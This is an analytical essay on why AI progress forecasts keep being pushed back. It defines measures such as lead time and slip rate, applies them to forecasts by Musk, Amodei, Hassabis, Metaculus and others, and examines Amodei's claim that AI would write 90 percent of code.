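# The "six months away" pattern in AI forecasts, and whether steady progress means a breakthrough is near

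## What "six months away" means and the terms needed to judge it

In April 2024 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would arrive around the end of 2025, as Fortune (2024) reported. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline*.

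People who build, fund or follow AI have made many such forecasts since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some have repeated them after the predicted date passed. These forecasts raise two questions. How much should we trust a short-term forecast when earlier ones from the same source have failed? And does the gradual improvement of AI systems in the meantime mean a breakthrough is near, or could it continue for years without one?

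"Six months" here means any wait between a few months and about two years. Musk's two waits, roughly twenty months and sixteen months, both fall in that range. A forecast this short is unusually easy to check because it comes due while its audience still remembers it. The older custom was to say "twenty years". Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted in the 1960s that within two decades machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Many later forecasters also chose a date about fifteen to twenty-five years ahead, by which time the person who made the forecast has often retired.

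### The Friedman Unit

The usual joke about forecasts that never come due is the Friedman Unit, a period of six months, which dates from the Iraq War. On 30 November 2003 Thomas Friedman, the foreign affairs columnist of the *New York Times*, wrote that the next six months in Iraq would be the most important in American foreign policy "in a long, long time". He was still giving similar deadlines in May 2006, when the media watchdog Fairness & Accuracy in Reporting collected his statements in *Tom Friedman's Flexible Deadlines*. *Thomas Friedman's Iraq Predictions* (Pipes 2006) put the count at "no less than fourteen" over two and a half years. The blogger Duncan Black, who writes as Atrios, then coined the unit. Kenny, writing for the site PR Watch, credited him with the term and complained that many officials and pundits were moving the goalposts in the same way.

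The unit is approximate, since fewer than half of the statements name six months exactly. In others Friedman spoke of "the next few months" or of six to nine months, and once of "the next year to six months—probably sooner". He also seldom predicted success or failure. He usually claimed that the coming months would reveal whether a decent outcome was possible, which was compatible with almost any turn of the war. When a CNN interviewer raised the repetition, he answered that "the story's evolving", according to the transcript in ThinkProgress' *Friedman defends repeated prediction that the next six months are crucial*. This defence has some merit, because Iraq did hold elections and adopt a constitution during those years, and each could pass for a new test. But as The American Prospect pointed out, a window of opportunity cannot keep moving forward for ever. If the first six months had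 really been decisive, there would have been no reason to call the next six decisive as well.

The comparison with AI is apt in one respect, which is that a speaker predicts an event within a short time without saying what would count as the event, then gives a similar time again when the first runs out. The LessWrong Wiki's unsigned entry *Friedman unit* makes the comparison directly. Its writer had heard colleagues in AI promise spectacular success in "3-5 years" since at least 2000. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspected the same of technology executives, whose breakthrough seemed to him "always the same amount of time away".

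The comparison also fails because no statistic from a war measures the distance to a turning point. The American Prospect's *Soldier On* set the Friedman Unit against American deaths in Iraq and found that the six months to the end of March 2007 had been the worst of the war, with 532 dead. That was strong evidence that things were going badly, but no death count could have settled whether a decent outcome was still possible. AI researchers repeat several measurements on successive models, so an observer can ask whether the technology moved closer to the forecast event while the forecaster moved the date back. Friedman's critics had no good way to ask that about the war. AI forecasters also tend to say that something will happen, which is a bolder claim than saying the public will soon know more.

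### Transformative AI and AGI

How to judge a "six months away" forecast depends on which event the forecaster has in mind. The broadest candidate is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A later Open Philanthropy note stressed the size of the change to distinguish the term from looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

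Karnofsky knew that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed version. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at a cost in the same range as human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
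- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might become.

He warned that neither definition strictly implies the other. The condition about jobs and wages concerns what systems could do, so a convincing demonstration might satisfy it while nearly everyone still had a job. The rough definition requires that society has actually changed. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about the AI of a given year and still disagree on whether "transformative AI" had arrived.

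Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities, which match people's across nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) groups it with "human-level AI" and "high-level machine intelligence" because all three terms focus on systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. Karnofsky wanted a term that required neither quality. A system could be transformative without being AGI if it transformed society by speeding up one vital branch of science but remained poor at most of what people do.

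AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, defines it mainly as the ability to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collected three statements that heads of AI companies made around January 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind required a system to exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and thought such a system was probably a handful of years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of models becoming better than people "at almost everything" over the next two or three years. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but did not define that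 understanding. Because the three statements don't share a definition, they can't be treated as forecasts of the same event.

The choice of event can move a forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later.

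### Lead time, resolution criteria and base rate

The lead time of a forecast is the time between the day someone makes it and the date it gives for the event. This is simple to measure when a forecast gives a single date, but forecasts often don't. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of that year, then added "no later than next year", as NDTV reported. The lead time is eleven months by the first date and nearly two years by the second. Later disputes over whether he missed will depend on which date is used, so anyone recording the forecast should enter both.

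Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. "Smarter than any one human" has none, since it doesn't specify the tasks, the humans or who would judge. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the critic Gary Marcus (2026) compares Musk's statements of 2024 and 2026 and concludes that Musk made essentially the same prediction and quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027. That is a fair reading of the tone, but the wording changed. A system could do every digital task superbly and still fall short of the cleverest person at running a kitchen or calming a patient. Without criteria, nobody can say whether Musk repeated his forecast or narrowed it. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply. A bet would have helped, no matter who won, because the two men would have had to write down what they were betting on.

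A good forecast also includes a probability. Words like "might" and "probably" let the speaker reinterpret the claim later. Karnofsky stressed his uncertainty, but in 2016 he still put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. Readers can compare such a number with other people's and see when the forecaster changes it, although one outcome cannot prove it right or wrong.

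A base rate is how often events of a given class happen, and it serves as the starting estimate for a new case before looking at its details. The hard part is choosing the class. Karnofsky mentioned two transitions of the relevant size in roughly the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. He used them only to argue that a third would not be unprecedented, but they also show how much a base rate can vary. Two events in 10,000 years give a chance of about 1 in 10,000 for any given half-year, while one event in 300 years gives about 1 in 600. Neither figure accounts for what AI systems can do today, so either can serve only as a starting estimate.

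The forecaster's own record is a different class. Fortune noted that Musk had for years described self-driving Teslas as just around the corner, that he had once planned flights to Mars by 2024, and that the Cybertruck had come out more than two years late. This record is evidence about Musk's dates, not about how close the technology is, but people who quote it often treat it as evidence of both.

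### Four events that forecasts run together

A person who says that AI "will do" some kind of work within a year may mean any of four things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish capability, deployment and societal transformation, and note that these may come at different times. Capability should be divided further into scoring well on a test and achieving something in a laboratory.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest to settle, because someone can run the model and check its score, but they are also the easiest to read too much into. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks for the test to distinguish between them. Some test questions also leak into models' training data, and the scores then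 overstate the models' ability.

An ability shown in a laboratory is stronger evidence than a test score, because the system does real work that nobody prepared as a test. The conditions are still favourable, since the developer picks the problem, decides how much computing to use and has experts at hand. A possible example dates from November 2026. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. He added that Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof stands, few forecasters would have listed it among the likely achievements of 2026. It would still be weak evidence of how well the same model handles an insurance claim, and in the same issue Zvi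 judged AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

Wide use begins when people outside the laboratory rely on the system for ordinary work. It depends on price, reliability, law and habit, which benchmarks don't measure. An effect on the economy is a further step. It should appear in output, wages or productivity, but economists have to separate it from everything else that affects those figures.

Both skeptics and enthusiasts make bad arguments when they confuse these events. Marcus's article contains two separate objections to Musk. He disputes the claim about ability by citing ten challenges he set for AI at the end of 2024, of which, by his own judgment, approximately none have been solved. He disputes Musk's claims about robots and growth by saying that AI has barely affected the world economy. Even if he is right about the economy, that does not refute a forecast that AI will be *able*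 to do all digital work by a certain date. Enthusiasts make the reverse mistake when they offer a test score as proof that jobs are about to disappear.

### Two measures of gradual progress

Two measures come up constantly in arguments about whether AI is getting closer to a leap, and both rest on the same simple curve.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the time horizon. Its researchers assemble tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, that range from a few seconds of work to many hours. They time skilled people on the tasks, and estimate the time where they have no such record, so that each task gets a length in human time. Then they run the AI model on every task, usually several times, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Models mostly succeed on short tasks and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve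 to that decline:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the task length, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter.

The hours in a time horizon are the time a human would need for the task, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish in minutes. The test tasks come with clear instructions and mostly with automatic marking, which much paid work lacks, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can take over half of the two-hour tasks an office worker does. Once a model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks in the set, METR has too few hard tasks left to locate the point where it would fail.

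The research institute Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to work around benchmark saturation. No single test is both hard enough for today's models and easy enough to measure those of several years ago, so Epoch combines many. It assumes that each model has one number for capability and that each benchmark has two numbers, one for difficulty and one for how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score again follows an S-shaped curve, this time based on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score about 50%. Epoch then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the scores it has collected. The index can compare two models that never took the same test if a chain of other models and tests links them, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

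Epoch sets the index's scale by convention, assigning fixed values to two reference models, so zero has no meaning and a score 10 percent higher does not mean 10 percent more intelligence. The method also reduces a model's abilities to one number, which can hide that a system is superb at mathematics and poor at prose. Among the four events, both measures belong with benchmark scores, and neither has a threshold marked "AGI" or "transformative". A forecaster who wants to use either measure has to choose a threshold first and justify it.

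## Forecasts whose date keeps moving

People who complain that AI is always "six months away" are describing a rolling forecast, which is a series of forecasts of the same event by the same source whose lead time (the predicted wait) does not shrink as time passes. A single wrong date is not a rolling forecast. The event and source must stay the same because a later date for a different event does not revise the earlier forecast, and two people who give different dates may simply disagree.

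### The slip rate

The slip rate measures how fast a forecast date moves. Suppose someone says on day t₁ that an event will happen on date D₁, and on a later day t₂ says that it will happen on date D₂. Then

slip rate = (D₂ − D₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

A builder says in January that a house will be ready in December, then in July that it will be ready the following March. The completion date has moved back three months in six months, so the slip rate is 0.5. The lead time has still fallen, from eleven months to eight.

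The lead time changes by (slip rate − 1) × the time that has passed. At a slip rate of 0, the date is fixed and the lead time shrinks by one day each day. At 1, the lead time stays the same, and above 1 it grows. A negative slip rate means the forecaster has moved the date earlier. In the strict sense, then, a rolling forecast has a slip rate of 1 or more.

A series with a slip rate just below 1 is not much more useful for planning than one at 1. If the slip rate s stays constant, the forecast date arrives after L / (1 − s), where L is the current lead time. The wait is therefore twice L at a slip rate of 0.5 and five times L at 0.8.

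Many people forecast "by the end of this year", which gives a slip rate of 0 between February and November and then a jump of twelve months in January. It is safer to compare statements from the same time of year, or to measure over several years. When a forecaster gives two dates, each needs its own calculation. The slip rate describes how the date moved but does not show why, since even a sensible forecaster's expected wait can stay constant for a while.

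### Misses, revisions, conditions and changed claims

A slip rate can't be calculated from a single missed forecast. The LessWrong writer jessicata, who collects and grades AI forecasts every year, lists one by Aidan McLau. He gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did. His forecast left a 40 percent chance of failure, so the miss showed little about how far off the event was. If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Zvi reported in November 2026 stands, another company's model helped solve a Millennium Prize problem eleven months after McLau's deadline.

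A forecaster who moves a date because of new evidence can say what that evidence was. Over time, such revisions should move the date sometimes earlier and sometimes later. A forecaster who already knows that the next revision will make the date later has no reason to wait to make it.

A conditional forecast applies only if its condition is met. In 2025 METR wrote that AI systems would be able to complete month-long projects on their own by the end of the decade if the trend of the past six years continued. If the trend breaks, that forecast will no longer apply, but it won't have been wrong. Musk has often made his forecasts about driverless Teslas conditional on regulatory approval, which he called "the big unknown" in April 2020. Such a condition excuses a missed date only if it was the reason for the miss. In October 2026 Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged that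 the main obstacles to expanding its driverless taxi service were still technological, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). He thought they might become mainly regulatory in the first or second quarter of 2027. Regulators are therefore unlikely to explain all the dates Tesla had missed by then.

The hardest case to spot is a series of different claims that sound alike. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered in 2024 to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. jessicata graded this prediction false. In 2025 he wrote that AGI was coming in 2026, "more likely than not". The date had moved a year in about a year, which looks like a slip rate of 1. But in the later statement, as jessicata quotes it,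 he mentioned neither his company nor the theorem test, so he may have been forecasting something else.

### Musk on AI smarter than people

Musk's forecasts of AI that surpasses people are one of the longest series available. On 8 April 2024 he said that AGI, if defined as AI "smarter than the smartest human", was "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024). In 2025 he expected "digital superintelligence" that year or, if not, "next year for sure". He gave the Davos forecast in January 2026. That June, according to NDTV, he told an audience that AI "unequivocally smarter than humans in every way" was probably no more than "a year or two away".

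In September Musk replied to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had reposted his own 2021 forecast that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this too conservative. The Russian technology site iXBT quoted him as saying that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or by 2028 at the latest (*ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, 2026).

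| Forecast made | Earlier date | Later date | Whom or what AI would surpass |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | End of 2025 | April 2026 | The smartest human |
| 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Any human at anything |
| January 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Any human |
| June 2026 | June 2027 | June 2028 | Humans in every way, including innovation |
| September 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | People in all fields |

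The wording varies, but all five forecasts describe AI that beats every person at almost everything, so it is fair to treat them as one series. Musk's post of 31 August 2026 doesn't belong in the series because he limited that forecast to digital work.

In the 29 months from April 2024 to September 2026, Musk's earlier date moved by 24 months, a slip rate of 0.83, and the stated wait fell from about 20 months to 15. If "2028" means the end of that year, his later date moved by 32 months, a slip rate of 1.1, and the wait rose from 24 months to 27. His series is therefore a rolling forecast in the strict sense by the later date and narrowly misses being one by the earlier date. The slippage also got faster. Both dates moved by a year in the eight months from January to September 2026, a slip rate of 1.5.

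Whether Musk's date has moved earlier or later depends on which forecast the comparison starts from. Before April 2024 he had forecast AGI by 2029, according to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*, so Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, described the April statement as an acceleration. Musk's date has repeatedly moved later since then, but it is still earlier than 2029, which has not yet come.

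The jump forward was still a mistake. Both dates in the April 2024 forecast have passed, and in June 2026 Musk was still predicting AI that would be "unequivocally smarter" than people. jessicata graded his forecast for 2025 "mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate.

### Musk on self-driving cars

Musk has been forecasting self-driving Teslas for longer than AGI, and those forecasts are easier to check because anyone can see whether a car has a driver. In October 2014 he thought that by 2023 people would be able to fall asleep in a car and wake up at their destination. As with AGI, he soon moved the date earlier. In December 2015 he told Fortune that Tesla would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years". In June 2016 he said that autonomous driving was basically a solved problem and that complete autonomy was less than two years away.

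The predicted wait then shrank. By February 2019 he expected full self-driving within the year and said this was "not a question mark". His predicted date had moved from the end of 2017 to the end of 2019 since December 2015. It had slipped 24 months in 38 months, a slip rate of 0.63. Anyone extending that trend would have expected full self-driving fairly soon.

Elon Musk's forecast wait for a fully self-driving Tesla did not shrink between July 2020 and July 2023. In July 2020 he was confident that Tesla would complete the basic functionality for "level five autonomy" that year. Level 5 is the top of the industry's scale and means a car that needs no human intervention. He again gave the end of the current year as the date in January 2021, April 2022 and May 2023. In July 2023 he expected full self-driving, "four or five" on the same scale, "later this year", though he added that he had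 been wrong before and might be wrong again. Both July forecasts had a lead time of about five months. The date had moved three years in three years, a slip rate of 1.

By then he was also making narrower forecasts. In July 2025 he told investors that some owners would be able to use their Teslas unsupervised in certain areas by the end of that year. Fifteen months later Elluswamy gave shareholders a new date, the second quarter of 2027, as Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* reported. Over those 15 months the date had moved by 15 months if measured to the start of the quarter, or 18 if measured to its end, a slip rate of 1.0 to 1.2.

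The predicted event had also changed. Under the new plan, owners can put their cars into Tesla's Robotaxi network, and the cars will drive unsupervised only in the districts the network serves. Tesla has told owners with an older onboard computer, some of whom paid for self-driving, that their cars cannot run the unsupervised version. Musk had separately forecast in July 2025 that owners would be able to add their cars to the fleet during 2026. Measured against that forecast, Elluswamy's date is a delay of about six months in fifteen months, a slip rate of only 0.4. His date therefore continues the repeated postponement of unsupervised personal driving, but the forecast about joining the fleet is merely late.

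Some of Musk's shorter forecasts about Tesla products did come true. In January 2025 he said that a paid driverless service would start in Austin in June, and it started on 22 June, though with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. In January 2026 he said that Tesla would start producing the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in April, and it did, but very slowly.

In April 2019 Musk forecast more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, and in April 2025 he forecast millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of 2026. Texas records from 21 October 2026 listed 811 Teslas authorised for driverless operation, made up of 449 Cybercabs and 362 Model Ys. By late November Tesla was running taxis without a supervisor in the car in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, but it still put a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area. ABC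 Color reported that Elluswamy said at the October 2026 investor call that there was a clear path to millions of vehicles, but gave no timetable.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has offered fully autonomous rides in San Francisco since 2022 and operated in 15 American cities by November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. So driverless taxis arrived while Musk's dates for Tesla kept slipping. But Waymo drives only within mapped-out service areas, and in Los Angeles it still could not take passengers to or from the airport. If Musk's 2014 claim meant a car that will take a sleeping passenger anywhere,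 nobody sells one yet.

### Amodei's "two or three years" and Anthropic's window

Leaving aside those about computer code, Dario Amodei's forecasts look like a perfect rolling series. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a certain kind of human-level AI "could happen in two or three years". In January 2025 he again gave two or three years. Taken at face value, the expected window moved from 2025–2026 to 2027–2028 while the lead time stayed the same, so the slip rate was 1.

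However, the two forecasts describe different systems. In 2023 Amodei was talking about a model that would seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour. In 2025 he meant AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks, which he also called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". An hour's conversation is a far easier standard than original research or running a long project. By August 2026 chatbots had arguably met the 2023 standard in text. If so, Amodei's first forecast had not failed, and his second was a new, harder one.

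The descriptions "generally well educated" and "highly intelligent" differ too much to count as a single event, so they can't be used to calculate a slip rate. But the suspicious reading has some merit. The two descriptions overlap a good deal, and Amodei never said in 2023 how much would remain to be done after a model passed the conversation test. Listeners could easily have taken both statements to mean that human-level AI was two or three years away.

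News reports can also mislead readers by leaving out when a forecast was made. In June 2026 NDTV reported that Amodei expected AI to be better than people at almost everything not much later than 2027, but it didn't date the remark. Without that date, readers can't calculate the forecast's lead time, and they can mistake an old quotation in a new article for a repeated forecast.

Anthropic as a company gave a more specific forecast in 2025. It expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027" and listed what they would be able to do:

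- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines;
- use all the interfaces available to a person doing digital work;
- reason through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or even weeks;
- interface with the physical world.

In December 2026, Anthropic still has some weeks left even on a strict reading of "early 2027", so the forecast is neither a miss nor a rolling forecast. The reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be strong evidence that the Nobel condition is met in mathematics, but the condition covers most disciplines. A reader of jessicata's list also pointed out that Nobel-level discoveries usually take years, whereas Anthropic mentioned tasks lasting weeks at most. A system might therefore match a laureate on two-week tasks without ever making a discovery worth a prize.

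### Hassabis's change of date

Hassabis's date for AGI moved later and then earlier. In 2025 he used the ability to invent new scientific conjectures as a benchmark for AGI and said it was "probably like 3-5 years away", or about 2028 to 2030. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AGI was "5 to 10 years away", or about 2031 to 2036. In May, after Google's annual developer conference, he told Axios that he expected it by 2029 or 2030, NDTV reported. At Stanford, about ten days after the conference, he said "2030 plus or minus a year".

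Marcus, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compared the Davos and Stanford statements and sided with the slower one. The middle of Hassabis's range moved abruptly, from mid-2033 at Davos to about the start of 2030 in May. That is three and a half years earlier in four months, a slip rate of about −10. The rate is so extreme mostly because the interval is short, and it would be silly to extend it into the future. The late end of Hassabis's range was still 2030 in May 2026, as it had been in 2025.

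The series doesn't fit the "always the same wait" pattern, but it raises doubt about whether Hassabis kept the same definition of AGI. At Davos he repeated his demanding definition, which included the creativity to devise a theory like general relativity or a new style of art. He also included physical skill, and said that systems were "nowhere near" the creative standard. In May he pointed to AI agents that were starting to work in practice. Better agents are a reason to expect more useful AI, but they don't obviously bring that level of creativity or physical skill three years closer. Either he had learned something else by May or he was using a looser definition of AGI, and a forecaster who moves a date this far should say which.

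### The Metaculus medians

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts on thousands of questions. Each question has written resolution criteria, which Musk's and Hassabis's statements lack, making those statements hard to compare. Two of the questions concern general AI. The "weakly general AI" question requires one system to pass several tests, including an old video game and a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The "first general AI system" question is harder and also requires the system to assemble a model car.

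On 31 August 2025, the median forecast date for weakly general AI was 19 April 2027. By 26 July 2026, it was 23 August 2028. The forecast had moved 492 days later in 329 days, a slip rate of about 1.5. The lead time grew from under 20 months to about 25.

The median forecast for the first general AI system moved only about three months later in about a year, to October 2032. That is a slip rate of roughly 0.26, and the lead time fell to a little over six years. If the slip rate stayed at 0.26, the median date would not arrive until around the end of 2034, two years later than now forecast. However, the crowd may not keep revising its forecast at the same rate.

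The easier milestone slipped much more than the harder one, narrowing the gap between the two medians by about a year. This is odd, because if forecasters had simply become more pessimistic about AI, the harder milestone should have moved back at least as far. One possible explanation is that the easier question requires someone to put a single system through a particular set of tests, including an old video game that developers have little reason to bother with. The date could then slip even while the systems improve.

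Metaculus's original date of April 2027 has not arrived yet, so the 1.5 reflects a change of opinion rather than a failed forecast. A crowd is also only loosely "the same source", because newcomers can shift the median even if no earlier forecaster changes their mind. Around 1,800 people had forecast the easier question by July 2026.

### Kokotajlo's revisions and OpenAI's research intern

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. He and his co-authors gave a rough median of 2028, a year later than the title suggests, for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer but much faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo later postponed his dates, but in April 2026 he, Eli Lifland and Halstead moved them earlier again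 in a *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* for their organisation, the AI Futures Project. They estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

These forecasters revise their date on evidence, as they should. They publish a model, say which measurements feed into it, and let the results move the date earlier or later. Their current date may still be wrong, because a model can respond to every new measurement and yet depend on a bad assumption about what the measurements mean.

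The press has been slower to follow the second revision. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, Voss (2026) reported in October that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January, but the April update had already replaced that date. The article also mixes up milestones, later giving 2034 as the date for superintelligence and the early 2030s for autonomous coding. Those dates closely match Lifland's 2025 medians of May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. A reader who relied on the headline would calculate a slip of seven years in nine months, or about nine years per year. Most of that would come from comparing a date for AI coders with one for something far more powerful.

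In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. The date did not move, so the slip rate was 0, and the lead time of about eleven months was well within the "six months away" range.

OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. This fits the definition, and real interns need help too, but many people would imagine a much more independent worker from the word "automated".

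Unlike most forecasters, the company also controlled how much computing power and staff time went into the project, wrote the definition and judged the result. Meeting a goal by one's own measurements is weaker evidence of foresight than making a forecast that an outsider confirms. OpenAI's next target, a fully fledged automated AI researcher by March 2028, is harder to meet through the choice of definition alone, because the system must work without much of the human help that the intern still received.

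## The prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code

Amodei's forecasts about code are easier to check than his forecasts of human-level AI, because Anthropic and other companies publish figures on how much of their code AI writes. He made the first in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Asked whether AI would help people do more or leave them without work, he used programming as his example. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

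Amodei expected the first of these forecasts to come true ("I think we'll be there") but only called the second possible. The first was due between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026. He gave no probability for either and didn't specify whose code he meant.

He said a programmer would still have to set the conditions, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to what colleagues had written and judge whether the design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as they had to do those parts. He expected AI to take over these "little islands" eventually, but gave no date.

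### Amodei's claim that the forecast came true

In September 2025, as the forecast period ended, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He added that people thought his forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90 percent figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams", but "not uniformly".

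The second answer takes back much of the first, but the first made the headlines, as in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, compared the statements in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded that the forecast had probably failed. The answer depends on which code counts, and there are three plausible readings:

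- All code that professional software engineers write, at any company.
- Merged code at Anthropic, meaning code that goes into a shared code base, where colleagues may use it or the company may deploy it.
- Any useful code at Anthropic, including short scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

Redwood Research judged the forecast mainly by merged code at Anthropic, which it considered a charitable choice. It estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of that code in autumn 2025, although a minority of teams had reached about 90 percent. If any useful code counted, the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50, but it was hard to measure. The estimates rested partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders could not check them, but they fit the higher figures Anthropic published later.

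The forecast did much worse if it covered all code. In autumn 2025 The Information asked Claude about the forecast, and Claude gave Amodei an F. It estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but a better source also found a share far below 90 percent. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) cites a study in the journal *Science* of functions written in the programming language Python on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AI had written about 29 percent of the functions from the United States and a smaller share of those from other countries.

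The broadest reading fits Amodei's words best. He was answering a question about jobs across the economy, and he said "the code" without limiting it to Anthropic. A listener in March 2025 had little reason to think he meant only one company, or only some of its teams.

Redwood Research was more troubled by Amodei's failure to admit the miss than by the miss itself. It wanted Anthropic to publish an official figure and explain how it had counted, for example in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. It also said in his defense that people often left out "may" when quoting the twelve-month forecast.

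In February 2026 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that AI writing 90 percent of code had "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He recalled making the forecast "eight or nine months ago", but it was eleven. That error would move the deadline from September 2025 to November or December.

### How late the 90 percent came

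Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Nolan reported that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70 to 90 percent. Cherny had not written any code himself for more than two months, which may have influenced his estimate for the rest of the company.

The first official figure for merged code came in June, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share at more than 80 percent in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leadership estimated the share at more than 90 percent if scripts and experimental code were included, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Redwood had pointed out the same gap the previous autumn, and it may explain why Anthropic's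 finance chief, Krishna Rao, spoke of "90%-plus" in a podcast.

The newest figure comes from the documents for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code base in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not define "contribution", which could mean a line, a single change or a set of changes. The company also warned investors that no third party had verified several of its operating figures.

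If Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code within three to six months, the midpoint of his forecast was 4.5 months, or late July 2025. In May 2026, 14 months after the forecast and just over three times the midpoint, Anthropic still said only that AI wrote more than 80 percent of its merged code, so the share had probably not passed 90 percent. September 2026 was 18 months after the forecast, four times the midpoint and three times the outer limit.

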